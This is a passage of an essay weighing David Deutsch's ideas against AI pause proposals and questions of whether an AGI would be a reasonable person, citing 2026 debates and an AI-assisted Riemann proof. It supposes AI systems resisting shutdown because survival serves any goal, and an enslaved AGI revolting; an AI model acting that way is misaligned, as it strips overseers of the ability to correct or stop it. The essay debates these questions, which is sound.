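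For AI restrictions to bring growth down to that level, they would have to stop progress in almost every other field too. The writer H.F. considered something similar, a world in which people remained the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, with AGI banned or never invented and even narrow AI hardly better than today's. After readers criticised the idea, H.F. added a note in January 2024 saying that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic.

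### What enforcement would take

Enforcement is the strongest link between a ban and a static society, because it could lead governments to suppress ideas. Barnett's argument starts from the falling cost of AI. In 2023 he estimated that training a human-level system might eventually take about 10²⁴ calculations, which would cost around $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computing had been halving every two or three years, and in image recognition, better methods had been halving the computing needed about every nine months.

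Barnett estimates that if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, falling hardware costs alone could offset the increase in about a decade. If methods also kept improving at the rate he cites, the cost of training a given system would halve about every seven months, and the increase would be offset in two years. A ban would probably slow the search for better methods, since money and talent would leave the field. But Barnett thinks governments would have to police what researchers write and say to each other to stop that search altogether.

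Barnett recalls the "freedom tag" that Nick Bostrom imagined in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Everyone would wear one around the neck, its cameras and microphones would record all the time, and software would alert an officer to anything suspicious. Barnett also fears that the habits of such a regime would outlast it, and points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans long after reunification. He accepts that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen, but he doesn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe is strong enough.

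Supporters of restrictions reply that they want to control machines and can do so while leaving ideas alone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced largely through the specialised chips that AI depends on. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's papers. People could also keep building AI tools below the limits.

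Aguirre's answer works as long as dangerous AI needs a huge data centre. If better methods keep reducing the computing required, governments will have to keep lowering the limit until it covers equipment owned by universities and small firms, and eventually home computers. A pause of a few years needs little more than inspections of large sites, whereas a ban meant to last centuries might need the policing that Barnett describes. Belrose thinks a global pause is very unlikely. If she is right, the tyranny she fears would not arise, though countries might still adopt partial pauses that she thinks would do harm.

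Governments have already held back some technologies without watching everybody. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became babies. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. But AI offers quick military and economic advantages that embryo editing does not, so governments would have more reason to cheat on AI restrictions and would need stricter checks on each other.

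### Can people criticise the ban?

Deutsch judges political institutions by Popper's test of how easily people can remove bad rulers and bad policies without violence. Most proposals for an AI pause do well on this test. A speed limit doesn't stop drivers from arguing that it is too low. A law against training very large systems would also leave people free to publish papers on why such systems are safe and to vote for politicians who promise repeal. An anti-rational meme, by contrast, damages its holders' ability to think of objections.

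A follower of Deutsch can reasonably reply that people also criticise ideas by testing them, and a ban on building AI forbids the tests most likely to prove the ban wrong. The victims of a harmful system released by a company can complain, but patients who die because a ban delayed a cure will never know that AI would have found it. So a bad ban may survive longer than a bad product, even where everyone can speak freely. This is a reason to give a pause an end date, so that its supporters have to make their case again, and to permit the experiments most directly relevant to the danger.

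So far, people have argued about pauses freely and often rudely. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the versions governments would most likely adopt would set safety back. He also calls supporters of a moratorium on data centres Luddites. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that he never backs up this name-calling with an argument, and notes that members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are proposing such a moratorium. Shaming people for their opinions is one of the warning signs in Deutsch's theory, but the people being shamed here still argue back.

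### Stagnation with AI as well as without it

People who warn about AI risk also fear stagnation. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* applies this definition to AI and concludes that a global pause is itself risky because it makes stagnation more likely. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, and a more than 50% chance of disaster or severe decline within a century without AI. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help.

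Bostrom's concern is whether stagnation is permanent. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, a delay of more than ten million years would be worth it if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett finds the assumptions weak, partly because they treat people alive today as replaceable. He also doubts that a civilisation would keep its values through such a long wait. On Deutsch's theory, a society that stood still for that long would perish when it met a problem it could not solve, so Bostrom's delay would make sense only if people kept creating other knowledge in the meantime.

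Advanced AI could itself make a society static. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers of rapid progress. Deutsch thinks punishment alone is too weak to keep a society static. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, or one for every 180 people, and the regime still fell. AI could watch everyone at far lower cost. Bostrom's freedom tag would use AI of this kind.

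Static societies also have another weakness that AI might remove. They need a small creative class to solve new problems, and that class's ideas can start a revolution. If AI could solve those problems instead, rulers could do without the class. So a society might become static by building AI as well as by banning it, and someone who fears stasis has to compare the two dangers before choosing a policy.

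### The proposals of 2026

The restrictions now under discussion differ most in how they would end. According to Shapira in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball debate ban superintelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to ban superintelligence on the terms of the institute's 2025 statement. Barnett's worry applies to the demand for a consensus on safety, because experts might never agree. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is meant to react to what the people want. Reacting in this way leaves room to correct mistakes if the first big mistake is survivable.

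*AI 2040*, the sequel to *AI 2027*, recommends a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41* dismisses this as a return to the mood of early 2023. It is at least easier to tell whether a date has arrived than whether a consensus has been reached, although the two governments could agree to extend the delay.

Sam Altman, who calls Deutsch's book his favourite, made a more flexible proposal with his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman says the limits can rise as confidence in the safeguards increases and as people become more capable (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned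 AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The plan has no end date, but it includes a way to loosen the rules. Its weak point is who decides that the safeguards are good enough. If the laboratories decide alone, outsiders will find it hard to correct them.

The laboratories would also need a way to measure how far an AI exceeds people. With a poor measure, they could appear to stay within the limit while building systems well beyond it, so both the measure and the limit would have to be open to revision.

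Anthropic has adopted restraints of its own. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in June the company proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause, which would let developers stop without committing them to it. Landymore reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for a "speed limit" on AI and delayed the first stage of training the company's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are far too short to make a society static, and since they are Anthropic's own policy, it can drop them as easily as it adopted them.

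The American government's action against Anthropic's Claude Fable model in June 2026 was much less structured. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, says the halt was carried out "like a clown show", with officials changing their reasons and Anthropic denying that the flaw they cited was unusual. He welcomed it anyway, because it showed that a government could stop a model. His fellow guest Prakash Narayanan said the government had used export controls, and called the episode "a little bit of a small tyranny". Fable returned in November, when Anthropic released a newer version to the public. But if officials won't settle on a reason for a ban, nobody can show that the reason is mistaken or no longer applies.

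## Whether an AGI would be a person who can be reasoned with

Deutsch fears neither today's AI nor AGI, but for different reasons. He treats today's AI as an ordinary technology and compares it to driverless cars, where people argue about how many deaths they will accept and engineers then build to that standard. He thinks an AGI would be a person because it could create explanations, and that we could live with it as we live with each other. Reuben Adams interviewed Deutsch in February 2026 because Adams found his views on AI risk puzzling. According to Audible's description of the interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, Deutsch believes that AGIs "will pose no greater risk than humans".

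### Why a computer could be a person

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. The chip in a washing machine is one, because programming a general-purpose chip became cheaper than building special circuits. In 1985 Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could simulate any physical object. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer do whatever a brain does.

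This reasoning shows that the program exists, but not how to write it. Deutsch accepts this and says we lack the knowledge. The same gap weakens a popular argument on the other side, that neural networks must be able to reach AGI because any function can be approximated by some network. In Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a blogger's replies to critics, Ben Chugg of the Increments podcast answers that such a network may have to be impossibly large and may be nothing like the ones engineers build.

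Deutsch next argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Martin Rees disagrees. He notes that apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and thinks aliens may understand things that we never could. Deutsch said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an alien's special hardware could only be another computer. He argued that our brains could do the same computations, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that we could add more of both. So he thinks an AGI could be faster than us but could not have thoughts we could never understand. He told the investor Naval, in *The Deutsch Files I*, that superintelligence in that sense "can't possibly exist".

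This step is weaker than the first, because running a program is different from understanding it. Someone with enough paper and patience could work through a computer's weather forecast by hand and still not understand why it will rain. Deutsch also needs the claim that people can always find the explanation. That is a reasonable guess, given how much people have come to understand, but the universality of computers doesn't prove it.

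People may also understand far less in practice than they could in principle. Patel asked whether Americans who can't add up a bank deposit slip could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He compared them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Likewise, we might be capable of understanding an AGI's reasons but not have enough time to learn them.

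Deutsch also expects an AGI to have feelings. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons with chips one at a time. If the person kept behaving normally while their experience faded, experience would be something more than computation, which he rejects as dualism. Pinker replied that experience may depend on what brains are made of, and that we have no way to find out. The answer affects whether making an AGI work for us would be slavery, but it matters less for safety, since a machine that felt nothing could still resist.

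### Creativity against obedience

In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch said that if we want a machine to be creative, "then it can't be obedient". He applied his uranium example to machines. If engineers in 1900 had built a machine to solve the electricity problem, but had let it think only about knowledge they considered relevant, it could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks any such limit will exclude something the machine needs, so it will eventually get stuck.

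Static societies restrain people in a similar way, by keeping some ideas from ever occurring to them. Deutsch drew this connection himself when he told Pinker that fitting creativity into a stable society is an ancient problem, which people solved for most of history in ways that destroyed creativity. The Enlightenment's solution was traditions of criticism, and Deutsch wants to bring AGIs into those traditions as we do children. He thinks that making an AGI without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against both the AGI and humanity.

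Deutsch thinks that forcing an AGI to compute for us would be slavery, and the only outcome he can see is a slave revolt. He discussed this possibility with the economist Tyler Cowen in 2021. He considers such a revolt the most plausible way for AGI to cause a catastrophe, though he guesses that we won't make the mistake of enslaving AGIs.

Pinker agreed that a creative machine might need unlimited knowledge, but asked why it would need unlimited goals. A machine looking for a cure, he said, could consider every idea in chemistry without wanting to be free, unless someone had programmed it to want that. Deutsch replied that a creative system always has conflicting goals. The machine of 1900 would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar power, and for that it would need values it could change.

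This doesn't quite answer Pinker. Steam and sunlight are means of making electricity, and a machine could switch from one to the other without changing its final goal. Deutsch has a better case when solving a problem means changing it. If people want warm houses, insulation may be a better answer than more electricity, and a machine that can't question its orders will keep designing power stations. But a machine that suggested insulation would still be serving a further goal, keeping people warm, and the example doesn't show that this goal must also be open to change.

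Deutsch's history of static societies also suggests that creative minds can be kept obedient. On his account, people in those societies were creative enough to work out what their elders meant, yet they kept to custom for thousands of years. He could answer that they invented almost nothing, so an AGI like them would be useless as an inventor. But some captives do invent, as Andrei Tupolev did when he designed a bomber for Stalin while a prisoner. Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, as Deutsch might have expected. Such cases suggest that creative people can be made to serve, but not reliably.

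Deutsch says that when we are on the brink of AGI, "it will be imperative to tweak our laws", including those on education, so that AGIs don't become enemies of civilisation. If a laboratory were about to create an AGI before those laws were ready, his reasoning would seem to imply that the laboratory should wait.

### Would an AGI learn to be good?

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the thesis is true, an AGI could understand every argument against harming people and not care.

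Deutsch thinks that morality is objective and that people learn it as they learn science, by guessing and criticising. The standard objection is that facts can't establish what anyone ought to do. Deep Dish gives Deutsch's reply that facts can't establish a scientific theory either, but we can still use them to criticise one. For example, a bestselling book by a slave would not logically disprove the claim that providence intended black people to be slaves, but it would ruin many of the explanations people gave for slavery. The blogger adds that an AGI whose built-in drives conflicted with its best moral explanations could find ways around those drives, as people do.

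Lance Bush, who lectures in psychology at Cornell, objected that people disagree about what makes a moral explanation the best one, so criticism might not bring them to agree, just as it wouldn't make them agree on a favourite colour. Another reader, Ali Afroz, pointed out that a paperclip maximiser could explain that it makes paperclips because someone programmed it to. The blogger conceded that the original attack on the orthogonality thesis was confused, but still argued that we can't force other people to do what we want either.

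Even if morality is objective, an AGI might not learn it in time. People kept slaves for thousands of years although they were capable of understanding why they shouldn't. Hitler was a universal explainer too, and it took armies to stop him. Deutsch doesn't claim that upbringing always works. He told Pinker that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thinks we can do better with AGIs, partly because the people who make the first one will belong to our society and won't want it destroyed.

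### Speed and copying

Deutsch's figure implies about 80 such dangerous people among the 8 billion now alive, and everyone else vastly outnumbers them. Copying AGIs could remove that protection. Suppose there were a billion AGIs. If each developed its character separately, about ten would be dangerous at Deutsch's rate. If all of them were copies of one AGI, there would be a 1 in 100 million chance that all billion were dangerous. The average number of dangerous AGIs is ten in both cases, but a society might be able to stop ten and not a billion. The copies might come to disagree as their experiences diverged, but they would all start with the same faults.

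AI systems that Deutsch would not call AGIs already work in large groups. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 440 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

Deutsch told Patel that if a computer can think faster than a brain, people can keep up by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that this would be easy. An AGI would also have the advantage of running on fast hardware from the start, while people would still have to find out how to connect such hardware to a brain.

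The hosts of Increments, Chugg and Vaden, both doubt the case for AI doom but disagree about how much speed matters. Vaden argued that a person with a computer already thinks at the speed of silicon. He also argued, like Deutsch, that experiments would hold an AGI back. Chugg replied that people still do most of their creative thinking in their own heads, at "the speed of meat". He said that if everyone on a copy of the Earth had a silicon brain, their society would soon diverge from ours.

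Chugg has the stronger argument. Much of the guessing and criticising that Popper describes happens before anyone runs an experiment, so an AGI that thought a thousand times faster than people could do 83 years of such thinking while a parliament spent a month debating how to respond. The blogger also sided with Chugg, and now thinks it reasonable to be cautious "this one time", while still agreeing with Deutsch that an AGI could teach us whatever it knew. The blogger hopes for very capable AI tools but no AGI for now.

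### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2023 Deutsch told Pinker that he saw "no sign of AGI on the horizon". He told Naval that he used ChatGPT many times a day, but that it understood nothing. When he asked it for a picture of Socrates sitting among his friends, including a young Plato with a wrestler's build, it drew Plato bare-chested, and Deutsch could not get it to clothe him. He compared its mathematics to that of students who practise for tests without grasping the subject. He said of chatbots that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong", but he didn't expect them to prove that "or anything like it".

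The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. The proof showed that Deutsch was wrong by the standard he had set.

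Deutsch could reply that the proof was partly Alpöge's. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But that suggestion is far beyond anything a student could pick up by practising for tests. Deutsch had also ruled out "anything like it", which seems to cover Navier–Stokes, another of the million-dollar prize problems. OpenAI has a solution to it, though mathematicians dispute how much that solution owed to human work.

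Deutsch does not appear to have commented on the Riemann proof. In July 2026 he led a discussion called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence", listed in TCS's programme of talks, *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*. He evidently still thought that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, had important limits.

By then he had accepted a different test. In September 2025 Sam Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, as The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports. In his view, human thinking is "primarily about choosing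 motivations". The Riemann proof does not pass this test because Claude did not choose the problem, which had attracted Alpöge since his student days.

Some people suspect sceptics of making the test harder whenever AI passes it. A colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be creative because it has never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replies that a question takes years to become that famous, and that AI has been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year. Deutsch's test avoids this objection because quantum gravity is already famous and the AI only has to choose it. But companies want AI that works on whatever their customers ask for. Hall told Deutsch that if OpenAI's programmers produced a ChatGPT that refused to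 chat, they would throw it away as a failure, even if it was an AGI.

### What would count as an explanation?

Deutsch says nobody can define creativity, because a definition would confine it to a formal system and creative thinkers can always step outside one. If he is right, it will be hard to settle whether a machine is creative. De Toffoli and Duede propose in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a mathematical proof must be something people can share and learn from. We now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but we hardly know why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

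That is a shortcoming of the proof, but weak evidence that Claude wasn't creative. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, over more than 10,000 pages. Hardly anyone understands all of it, yet nobody doubts that the mathematicians were thinking.

The sociologist Harry Collins offers a criterion closer to Deutsch's in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries where the rules are fixed or the data are clean, as in chess or mathematics, but he thinks scientists also have to invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. Deutsch's example is Darwin, who gave the words "natural" and "selection" a new meaning that let him solve a very old problem.

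Deep Dish similarly claims that an AI trained only on music up to the sixteenth century would never arrive at the innovations of Bach's time. Researchers could look for evidence for or against Deutsch by training a model only on text written up to 1900, asking it how to supply the world with electricity, and checking whether it ever proposes uranium.

### Danger without explanations

An AI could be dangerous without passing any of these tests. Deutsch told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has never seen that pattern of trees, yet gets through them using knowledge in its genes. Nobody can reason with a wolf, and he thinks the chase takes no creativity. So on his own account, something that can't create explanations can still pursue a goal skilfully in a new place.

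Several of the blogger's readers argued that an AI needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because an AI with any goal will usually achieve more by continuing to exist. The blogger agreed, but denied that language models have goals of their own, and joked that Claude "happily dies billions of times a day" as people close their chats. Afroz answered that an AI that only behaves as if it had goals can do the same damage. Another reader, Sonnie Bailey, worried about AI making it easier for people to engineer a deadly disease, which doesn't require the AI to have goals or creativity.

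The mathematics of 2026 therefore creates a dilemma for Deutsch. If Claude created explanations when it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, AGI may already be here, and by his argument Anthropic may be enslaving a person. If it didn't, a machine that isn't a person can do work he thought such a machine couldn't do, and his hopes of reasoning with an AGI don't apply to it. He would then have to rely on engineers making AI safe the way they make cars safe, which works only if AI's failures, like car crashes, are small enough to learn from.
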